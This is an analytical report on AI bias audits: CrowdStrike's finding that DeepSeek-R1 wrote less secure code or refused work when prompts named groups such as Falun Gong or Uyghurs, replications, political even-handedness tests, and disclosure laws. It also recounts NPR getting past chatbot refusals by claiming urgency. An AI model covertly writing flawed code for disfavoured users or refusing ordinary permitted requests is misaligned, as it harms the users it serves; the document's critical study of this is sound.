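CrowdStrike gave the other models the same prompts. It published baselines for two Western models, identified only by size and type, but not how often they wrote flawed code when prompts mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs. Without those rates, readers can't tell whether the effect is specific to DeepSeek. CrowdStrike also says that a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 often showed "even more extreme biases", but gives no figures.

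Tom Uren, who writes a cyber security newsletter, noticed the missing figures within days. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025), he suspects CrowdStrike of cherry-picking "particularly egregious results", because it gives the rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts. He assumes the unpublished results were less bad, but still calls the published one "genuinely concerning".

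CrowdStrike's wording gives his suspicion some support. The company says sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe flaws by "up to 50%", so an example described as almost 50% must be near the top of the range. Uren's concern is also reasonable, because a programmer may never notice a missing security check, while a slanted essay is easy to recognise. The finding may be true, but the published figures don't show how large the effect is or how many topics it covers.

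### The judge and the 85 human scores

A model judge rated every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike doesn't say which score counted as vulnerable. One person scored 85 randomly selected answers with the same criteria, and the judge's accuracy in identifying vulnerable code was 91%, with an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of the judge's alarms that were right with the share of flawed answers it caught.)

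An accuracy of 91% on 85 answers means eight errors. If F1 has its usual definition, a score of 0.89 with eight errors means the judge correctly flagged between 31 and 34 answers. The person therefore labeled at least 31 of the 85 answers, or 36%, as vulnerable. That is well above every rate published for DeepSeek-R1 except the one for the Islamic State.

The most likely explanation is that the sample included answers from weaker models. In that case, the 91% is the judge's accuracy across several models, and its accuracy on DeepSeek-R1 alone could be higher or lower.

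Even for DeepSeek-R1 alone, 85 answers across 121 wordings would average less than one per wording. The judge erred on about 9% of the sample, while the disputed effect is between 4 and 8 points. If the judge raised false alarms slightly more often for code that mentioned Tibet, that could have produced a gap this large. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge or the human scorer could see the system message.

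### A replication that failed

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the forum user gersonkroiz describes several attempts to repeat the result with a colleague in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They compared two of CrowdStrike's trigger wordings with a control on 20 tasks, with five answers each, and found no noticeable difference. The result was the same when they had the judge answer yes-or-no questions about specific flaws.

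They then used CyberSecEval 4, a set of tests that CrowdStrike itself developed with Meta. It finds flaws with static analysis, which checks code for known errors without running it, so the result doesn't depend on a model judge. They again saw no noticeable difference, this time on 282 samples.

These results don't refute CrowdStrike's. In the first attempt, the judge found flaws in 85% of the control answers, more than four times CrowdStrike's baseline, so either the tasks or the judging standard must have been very different. With a baseline of 85%, an audit with 100 answers per wording would usually miss an increase smaller than about 11 points. Even the 282 samples would probably be too few to detect a gap of 4.4 points at flaw rates like CrowdStrike's.

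gersonkroiz is careful about this, warning that the failure may be due to the approach, that neither researcher has a background in security, and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design. With the 50 tasks and the judge's prompt, they could have run the original test.

The two researchers published their own prompts, answers and scores. A commenter who saw the 85% figure suspected that the tasks were too hard or the judge too strict, but after reading the answers agreed with the judge that DeepSeek's code was "wildly insecure" even without trigger words. People outside CrowdStrike cannot check its 19% figure in this way.

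### From unlikely to intentional

CrowdStrike was more cautious about the cause than many who cited it. It wrote that it lacked the information to explain the results and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models to produce insecure code. Its best guess was emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave differently in one narrow area also changes its behaviour in others. Training in line with Communist Party values might have taught the model to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with bad things, and so to respond badly to prompts that mentioned them.

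Six days later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). As evidence of bias, it cites a discovery that DeepSeek added the vulnerabilities only after it had finished reasoning. CrowdStrike had described something similar about refusals, not vulnerabilities. The think tank also lists Xinjiang as a trigger word, but CrowdStrike's list doesn't include it. It urges Congress to ban Chinese models from government devices and critical infrastructure.

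VentureBeat wrote that the model had refused in nearly half of the politically sensitive cases, but the 45% applies to Falun Gong alone. It also described a follow-up test in which DeepSeek built a web application for a Uyghur community centre and left its administration page open to anyone. VentureBeat wrote that the flaws "disappeared" when the researchers asked for the same thing in a neutral context. CrowdStrike reported that the neutral version, a website for a football fan club, also had some flaws, though far less severe ones. CrowdStrike repeated the Uyghur request "multiple times" and found severe flaws every time, but doesn't give the number.

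Another of CrowdStrike's examples rests on a single pair of answers, which can prove little. DeepSeek wrote secure code for handling PayPal payments when the prompt gave no context, but badly flawed code when the prompt mentioned a financial institution in Tibet. If the true rate of flaws were 19% with both prompts, about 15% of pairs would still have a secure answer to the first and a flawed answer to the second. With 50 tasks and five repeats, CrowdStrike would have had many such pairs to choose from.

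### Refusals to write code for Falun Gong

The refusals are much stronger evidence that DeepSeek-R1 treats some groups differently. It refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while the Western models CrowdStrike tested almost always complied. Even if the 45% comes from only 250 requests, the interval runs from 39% to 51%, and the difference from the Western models would still be significant after correcting for 120 comparisons. A refusal is also easier to recognise than a security flaw, so the result depends less on the judge.

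The model's written reasoning also supports this. In some of the refused cases, it described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and included a warning that helping might be against policy, then turned to the technical problem and set out a detailed plan. The final answer, however, was only a statement that the model couldn't assist. Because CrowdStrike ran the weights without DeepSeek's filters, it concluded that training had built the refusal into the model, and called this an "intrinsic kill switch".

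None of this shows that the code DeepSeek does write for Falun Gong is worse. If the model refuses 45% of the requests, the flaw rate applies only to the remaining 55%, and CrowdStrike doesn't say how it counted refusals in calculating such rates.

Other tests have found that DeepSeek's models avoid Chinese political subjects, although none of them involved writing code. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused 30.9% of requests based on Wikipedia pages about subjects such as censorship in China, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving factually grounded criticism of China.

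The 45% refusal rate may not carry over to other setups. When gersonkroiz gave DeepSeek-R1 programming problems on behalf of an invented company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology, the model solved them normally. It began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

Where the model is hosted may also matter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but when Amazon's cloud service hosted the same model, its answers did not. Anyone who repeats the Falun Gong test should therefore publish where the model was running.

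## Developers' own bias tests and their replies to outside audits

Developers who test their own models for bias should publish enough for others to check their figures, as should outside auditors such as CrowdStrike. Anthropic has released enough of its political bias test for outsiders to rerun it. OpenAI has released much less of its own test, and one of its main results comes from users' private conversations, which outsiders can't see.

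### Two tests of political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, which works out to one pair for each combination of 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of work on a topic, such as healthcare policy, from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses for even-handedness (whether the model helped both sides equally well), acknowledgment of opposing views, and refusals.

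| Model | Even-handedness | System message | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None | Lowest setting |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's | On |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Claude.ai's | Off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Claude.ai's | Off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None | Low |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's | Not stated |

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 performs similarly to Gemini, which scored three points higher, and is more even-handed than GPT-5, which scored five points lower. Sampling error doesn't explain why Anthropic treats three points as similar and five as a difference. If each pair is scored pass or fail and the pairs are independent, three points is nearly four standard errors, though pairs on the same topic are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. Three points may well be too small to matter, but Anthropic doesn't say how large a gap would matter.

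The difference in system messages is a bigger problem for the comparison. Claude ran with Claude.ai's system message, which includes an instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic discloses this and warns that system messages can appreciably change the results. GPT-5's 89% is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT, which has its own system message.

Sonnet 4.5 also judged its own answers. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 judge a subsample, and the two judges agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. But if each judge passed about 90% of pairs, the average in the main results, they would agree 81% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.57. The two judges' scores for the models correlated at 0.86, but with six models the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.98.

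GPT-5's and Claude's grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of responses in which one politely avoided the request or one was noticeably more persuasive. Claude graded those pairs as failures. Claude's standard seems closer to what most people mean by even-handed, but Llama's 66% score depends on that standard.

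Sonnet 4.5 fell short by the equivalent of about 80 pairs, but the even-handedness score also doesn't show whether the weaker answers went mostly to the left or to the right. Anyone can find out by rerunning the test, because Anthropic published the prompts, the judge's instructions and the implementation details. Its list of released material doesn't include the six models' answers, so an outsider has to generate new ones. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected the share of Sonnet 4.5's responses that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35% and recorded the change on the page.

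OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers four of the company's own models. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the four models, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason.

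The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions drew more bias than charged conservative ones, but this is hard to interpret because the questions aren't paired. On border policy, the charged liberal question is why the country funds "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one is why it doesn't use the military. The liberal questions may simply be more provocative, but readers can't judge because OpenAI published only ten of the 500.

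| | Anthropic, November 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, from five developers | Four, all OpenAI's |
| Subject | Mainly American politics | American politics and culture, in English |
| Comparison | The opposing side's request | The same topic with a different slant |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |
| Check on the judge | Two other models, with agreement rates | Reference answers, with no accuracy figure |
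| Prompts published | All | Ten |
| Judge's instructions published | All | A shortened version, with the details of all five faults cut |
| Answers published | None listed | A few examples |

Neither company describes a placebo condition. Anthropic could easily add one to its test by giving the model two differently worded requests for the same side and having the judge compare the answers. If 6% of those pairs also failed, Sonnet 4.5's shortfall would be no more than the ordinary variation between two answers.

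### Bias results in model cards

Developers also report bias tests in model cards, the documents they publish with a new model. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten sets of these tests from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, all on older models. They counted 23 tests of social bias, 14 of which used public benchmarks. Google and Meta mostly measured toxic language, answers to multiple-choice questions and the tone of texts about particular groups. Google also checked whether PaLM 2 got people's gender wrong in translation, but published no example prompts. In 17 of the 23 tests, the company assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer or started from openly harmful material. Such tests can miss bias in answers to ordinary requests, like one for a reference letter.

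Developers also differ in what they promise about politics. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, notes that Google has not announced efforts comparable to Anthropic's to make its models politically even-handed. xAI says it aims to "maximize" users' control, which is a policy, not a measurement. Gemini and Grok nonetheless scored slightly higher than Claude in Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, so a developer that documents less doesn't necessarily have a more biased model.

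Anthropic repeated its test on newer models and reported in *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. The prompts had been public for five months by then, so familiarity with them may have raised the scores, and Anthropic gives no score on new prompts. The company is working on a broader review with three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University.

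One of Anthropic's model cards has separate sections on political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. The summaries at the front of such cards are much vaguer. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as generally similar to its previous models on "bias and integrity", and in July it called Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. Each model in a series could be slightly worse than the one before and still fit such a description, so readers need each model's scores on the same test.

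### A low rate on private traffic

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. It doesn't give the sample size or a confidence interval. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.01%, an auditor needs about 30,000 responses with none biased.

The denominator matters more. It includes every recipe, translation and piece of code, and OpenAI itself attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. To get the rate among political responses, a reader has to divide by their share of the traffic:

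biased share of political responses = biased share of all responses / political share of all responses

OpenAI puts biased responses at 0.01% of all responses but doesn't publish what share of all responses are political. If that share is one in a hundred, 1% of political responses are biased. If it is one in a thousand, 10% are. The figure is therefore compatible with a model that is almost never biased and with one that is biased fairly often when politics comes up.

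The published rate also depends on the judge's errors. If GPT-5 thinking had wrongly flagged even 1% of unbiased responses, the measured rate would have been about a hundred times higher than the published one. The judge must therefore have flagged almost nothing, unless OpenAI first filtered out the non-political responses. A judge that flags so little may also miss many biased responses, and the low total can't show how many. OpenAI also doesn't say how high a score counts as a sign of bias. It must have set a threshold, because even the reference answers written to illustrate objectivity score above zero on its 0-to-1 scale.

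An outsider can check the definitions and logic of such a claim and try similar questions on the same model, but can't check how the company drew the sample or whether the judge was right about those responses. Users' privacy is a good reason not to publish their conversations, but it doesn't justify withholding the questions OpenAI wrote itself or the full instructions to the judge. OpenAI gives no reason for leaving those out. It may want to keep the questions out of training data, but holding back a random portion would be enough for that.

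OpenAI could publish the missing numbers without exposing any user. These are the dates and size of the sample, the number of political responses, the number flagged, the threshold, and the judge's error rates on a human-checked subset. OpenAI could also let an independent auditor read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish a separate count. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. These sessions may well improve the product, but they don't provide figures that others can recalculate.

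### Four replies to outside audits

When an outside audit goes against them, developers tend to reply that the auditor tested the wrong version, used unrealistic prompts, tested the API instead of the product, or picked out the worst examples. Each of these can be a sound objection. OpenAI's answer to Bloomberg, that out-of-the-box results might not reflect how customers use its models, was a version of the objection about the API. Often the auditor could have prevented the argument, and the developer could end it:

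| Reply | What the auditor should publish | What the developer should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong version | The model snapshot and the dates of the run | Which snapshot the product used on those dates, and results for the current one on the same prompts |
| Unrealistic prompts | Every prompt and follow-up, including failed attempts | How often users make such requests, and how the model answers the more typical ones |
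| API instead of product | The access route, system message, filters and search setting, with a matched sample from the product | Which safeguards the product adds, and results on the same prompts with them switched on |
| Selected examples | All the answers, with the number per cell | All the answers from its own rerun, not a few good ones |

Developers have objected for years that tests run through an API don't reflect what the public uses. For AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), researchers used their own software to put voters' questions to five models. Llama 2 described a nonexistent "Vote by Text" service for Californians. Meta replied that Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers*, an account of the same test, points out that the public could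 reach Llama 2 through chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe. Meta's reply therefore limits what the test can show about Meta's own products, but the findings still apply to the model.

The access route can change which model answers. When Anthropic's filters flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the company's apps passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, while the API returned a refusal, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The Claude Code app recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. An auditor who used the API could report a high refusal rate for Fable 5, while one who used an app could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to it. If the filters flagged prompts about one group more often than prompts about another, the two audits would measure different gaps between the groups.

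### The dispute over voting answers

In November 2026, the American broadcaster NPR reported on two tests of chatbots before the midterm elections. The tests mainly measured accuracy rather than bias, but the companies' replies followed the usual pattern. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises both tests and the replies.

The first test, by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), found that 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Claude got about one in three wrong. Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses internally and found them comparable.

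In Anthropic's own tests in April, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 used web search for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. A model without search has no information about a deadline change that came after its training. If IFPG's API requests ran without search, that alone could explain many outdated answers. IFPG could resolve this by publishing the matched responses and the search setting. Anthropic could name the missing safeguards and run the same questions on Claude.ai.

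For the second test, NPR posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts, four of the chatbots gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. OpenAI may be right, but its objection is not a denial that ChatGPT produced the lists. Full transcripts would show how hard NPR had to push. OpenAI could publish how often ChatGPT gives such a list to users who ask only once, and how many users ask again.

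Anthropic said that its two lists were framed as responses to the voter's own criteria. It also said that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations, or one in 10,000, during one week of September. That figure matches OpenAI's, but it measures how often people ask, not how often the answer is bad. Anthropic had also recently changed Claude.ai's default instructions on voting advice, so anyone who repeats NPR's test needs to know whether NPR ran it before or after the change.

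A developer's good score on a different test doesn't rebut an audit. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts, respectively. The test measured whether the models declined the 300 attempts at misuse and helped with the 300 legitimate requests, but not whether they gave voters the right deadline.

### The study of criticism of leaders

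The Oversight Board's bias study shows how far good disclosure can answer the usual objections in advance. In March 2026, the Board asked ten models for protest flyers, satirical limericks, yes-or-no opinions and texts about violence, targeting four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States don't. With five repeats, the Board planned 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced an answer. The models refused 34% of the flyers and limericks about targets in the places that enforce such laws, and 14% of those about targets in the other places.

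Tang (2026) reports in the Associated Press story *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that several AI companies did not immediately reply to questions about the study. An objection about the model versions tested would have been weak because the Board lists the exact model names, although its text shortens Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 to "Claude Opus 4" and "Claude Sonnet 4", the names of older models. A developer that considers the tested versions outdated could run all 1,400 requests on its newest model.

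The prompts are plain requests. The Board prints all seven templates but not the full list of 40 targets. The system message told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, which probably made refusals rarer. The API objection applies more to the news coverage than to the study. The Board switched off the cloud providers' extra filters and states that it didn't try to reproduce what app users see, but Tang writes that "Anthropic's chatbot" would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles when asked. Sonnet 4.5 did so all ten times through the API, but Opus 4.1 refused almost half of the requests for flyers and limericks about Britain, the United States, Chile and Japan.

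Errors in the automatic scoring are unlikely to explain the gap. Two people labelled each of 390 answers without seeing the automatic label, and their agreed verdict matched it in 380. The Board also used a mixed model to account for differences between places, and estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group, with a wide interval of 2.8 to 27.

The opinion results are weaker. Models that answered were more likely to endorse governments in the permissive group (p = 0.03) and to advise against protesting in the restrictive group (p = 0.02). The Board calls both differences significant, but neither remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for its three opinion questions.

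The Board acknowledges that the cause of the refusals is uncertain. But Nicolas Suzor, the Board member who helped lead the research, writes in a later article, *An Export We Don't Want*, that the "clear implication" is that the models somehow reflect repressive countries' speech restrictions. Taiwan complicates this explanation. It has strong protections for speech, but the models refused about 24% of requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 11% for the other four places in the permissive group. The models may be avoiding anything that touches on China, or trying to protect protesters from arrest. Requests for flattering flyers about the same leaders would have been a useful control. If the models refused those too, they would be avoiding the subject and not just the criticism.

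The Board gives refusal rates for every model, which largely answers the charge of selected examples, but it hasn't published the raw answers, and its figures conflict. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks, but a table on the same page shows it refusing 25% of those about Taiwan. The table would match the text if the figures for the two Gemini models were swapped with those for the two DeepSeek models, and the two GPT rows were swapped with each other. In that case, the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3. The averages over all ten models would stay the same, but anyone who quotes the table as printed may be attributing DeepSeek's refusals to Google. Google could rerun the 40 requests about Taiwan on the same snapshot, and the Board could publish its counts by model and country.

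## What procurement rules and laws require to be disclosed

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much to publish about their bias tests. Governments have started to ask for more, but the main American and European rules leave out much of what a reader needs to check a claim. New York City makes employers publish how many applicants a hiring tool assessed, and the EU requires some developers to keep detailed test records for regulators. Neither requires the prompts, control conditions and raw answers to be made public.

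### Federal purchasing

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

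The White House budget director issued instructions for carrying out the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, model, system or data cards, guidance for users, and a channel for reporting answers that violate the principles. Agencies that want more may also request the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests. The memorandum includes one example of a method, which is to test pairs of prompts on political topics.

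Agencies may also request the system message and benchmark scores that compare a model's answers to ambiguous and straightforward questions. BBQ makes that comparison, so a vendor could send its BBQ scores.

The phrase "results and method" is vague. A vendor could report that it tested prompt pairs on political topics and found the model even-handed 94% of the time. M-26-04 sets no minimum number of prompts and doesn't require a control condition, a confidence interval or a check on any model used as a judge. NIST published its statistical guidance two months after M-26-04. An agency could rerun the test with Anthropic's full set of prompts but not with OpenAI's ten sample questions, though both developers could say they had described their method.

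An agency can write stricter terms into its contracts. It should at least ask for a test run with the system message its staff will use.

M-26-04 tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". It gives no explicit reason, saying only that agencies should seek enough information to assess how a vendor manages risks. Protecting weights is reasonable because they are the product itself. But that reason doesn't justify withholding the prompts, the number of answers or the scoring rule, since none of these would let a competitor copy the model.

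Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate themselves. They benefit from good scores and can tune their models to popular benchmarks. An earlier procurement memorandum required independent evaluation of AI systems, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it. Hickok also criticises the lack of any minimum level of detail for the cards. The updated card for xAI's Grok 4.1, she notes, doesn't contain the word "bias". (Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is one of several that have asked the government to stop using Grok.)

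Her criticism is strongest for the mandatory documents, because a vendor can supply a card with no information about bias. Agencies could get that information through the optional requests, but only if they make those requests and check the answers.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Two weeks later, according to Hickok, the main federal website still didn't list which models or versions xAI and OpenAI supplied. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or before extending them. Hickok says xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so it could run until about March 2027 without the new terms. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

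Outsiders can't easily tell how agencies have applied the policy since then, because M-26-04 doesn't require agencies to publish what vendors send them. The lack of public bias results could mean that agencies never asked for any, or that they received them and kept them private.

### The FTC's proposal on suppressed accuracy

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive business practices, proposed a policy that would apply beyond government contracts. The FTC (2026) argues that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to pursue ideological goals they don't disclose.

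The argument is that companies market their systems as designed to give the best answer they can, and consumers rely on that, so a company misleads them if it secretly trains its model to put another goal ahead of accuracy. The difference matters to people who act on the answers. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the theory generally does not cover errors caused by technical limitations. A company can also pursue other goals if it discloses them prominently enough to change what users expect.

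A bias audit can't settle such a case by itself. It measures differences between answers, while the FTC's theory depends on what the company intended and told its customers. A model might favour one party because of its source texts, even if nobody planned it. A disclosure that satisfied the FTC would describe to users what a model was designed to do, but not how large the effect was or how anyone had measured it.

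The proposal also doesn't set a test for ideological bias. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the proposal doesn't define the line between routine safety training and prohibited steering. IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* raises the question of whether an accurate model would be one that is faithful to its training data, even if those data are skewed, or whether the data themselves would have to reflect reality.

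To show that a developer had steered a model, an auditor would need to compare it with the same model without the steering. If the steering was done through a system message, an auditor with the weights can run the model with and without that message. If it was done through training, usually only the developer has the earlier version. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that want the FTC to withdraw the proposal, argue that even this version would not be neutral, because developers make choices at every stage of training and so have no unaltered model to return to. This is a good objection to treating an earlier version as neutral, but comparing the two versions would still show what the later training changed.

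The groups also argue that the policy would violate the First Amendment by having the government judge which answers are accurate. They think its example of a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts singles out one side of a political debate. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, is more sympathetic. He agrees that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know if it pursues materially different goals from those they expect, but thinks other parts of the proposal depart from established legal analysis.

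Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that under the FTC's proposed policy, companies may break the law by training chatbots to avoid answers that discriminate against specific groups. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, objects that the FTC wrongly equates removing bias with making a system less accurate.

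Whether correcting a bias suppresses accuracy depends on the bias. If a model scores the same résumé lower under a Black name, correcting the score doesn't suppress any fact about the candidate. But if a developer adjusts predictions of loan repayment until every group has the same approval rate, some predictions may become less accurate. A developer accused of suppressing accuracy would therefore have a stronger defense with results from paired prompts than with equal outcomes for whole groups.

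The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) ended on 31 July. At the end of August, the official record still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would create no new legal duties by itself, because it would only announce how the FTC intends to apply existing law.

### New York City's published hiring audits

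New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is unusual in requiring employers to publish numbers. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results online.

Under Local Law 144, the summary gives the number of applicants in each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combination of the two. It also gives each group's selection rate and impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule also uses, although the law sets no passing mark. If the tool produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. A tool could rank one group lower throughout the upper half without changing that share.

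The employer publishes the counts, so readers can calculate confidence intervals, which the summary doesn't have to include. This is an advantage over most developers' model cards.

The rule for small groups is less well designed. Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, this could exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough to measure a selection rate of 20% to within about two percentage points. In an audit of 300, a group of six would have to be included because it makes up exactly 2%, although selecting one more of them would change the group's rate by 17 percentage points. The harm is limited because the summary must still give an excluded group's size and selection rate, along with the auditor's justification, so readers can easily calculate the missing ratio. The calculations also exclude applicants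 whose sex or race is unknown, and the employer must publish how many there were.

The larger problem is that these audits normally compare records of real applicants, who differ in experience and qualifications as well as in race and sex. A low impact ratio may therefore come from differences in experience or qualifications, and a ratio near 1 can hide a bias against a better-qualified group. Employers with too few records can use test data, but must explain how they obtained it. The law allows paired résumés as test data but doesn't require them.

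Local Law 144 can apply to language models. It covers tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other, or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. The law would therefore cover a language model whose ranking decides who gets an interview, but not one that only summarises résumés or one whose score counts exactly as much as an interviewer's. Even for a covered tool, the published audit summary doesn't have to include the prompt or the model snapshot, so an employer could publish valid figures for a tool whose underlying model had since changed.

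Few employers have published audit reports or the required notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and those without a report may not use a covered tool.

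A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller gives better evidence of weak enforcement. New York City's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado has moved away from requiring bias tests. Its 2024 AI law would have made developers document their testing for the businesses that use their systems (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the new version focuses on disclosure and drops the bias audit requirements.

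The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers of tools for decisions such as hiring, lending and insurance to tell the businesses that use them about intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, starting on 1 January 2027. Because only known limitations must be disclosed, a developer that has never tested its tool for bias has less to disclose than one that tested it and found a gap.

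The law's requirements on versions are more useful. Developers must keep version identifiers and records of changes for at least three years. A person turned down with the help of such a tool can request its name, developer and version number, as far as the business has them. An auditor could use that information to test the right system, although a hiring product's version number doesn't necessarily identify the snapshot of the language model inside it.

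The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) applies these duties to products built on other companies' language models. A company that sells such a product for consequential decisions must obtain the documentation for the underlying models and pass it on. A developer that withholds information as a trade secret must cite its legal authority and still provide enough to satisfy the law. In one of the draft's examples, an automated score counts as much as the interviewers' scores. Colorado would require that a rejected candidate be told about the score, but New York City's rules wouldn't cover the tool.

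Colorado scheduled a hearing on the draft for 26 October. Enforcement may take longer because xAI has challenged the original law in court. PPC Land reports that an April court order bars the state's attorney general from enforcing that law, or any legislation amending it, until the rules are complete and the court has ruled.

Other states encourage employers to run audits without requiring them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates*, California's civil rights rules let employers cite their audits when defending against discrimination claims, and a Connecticut bill takes the same approach. An employer with a bad result has little reason to mention it, so the audits that become public this way will tend to be favourable.

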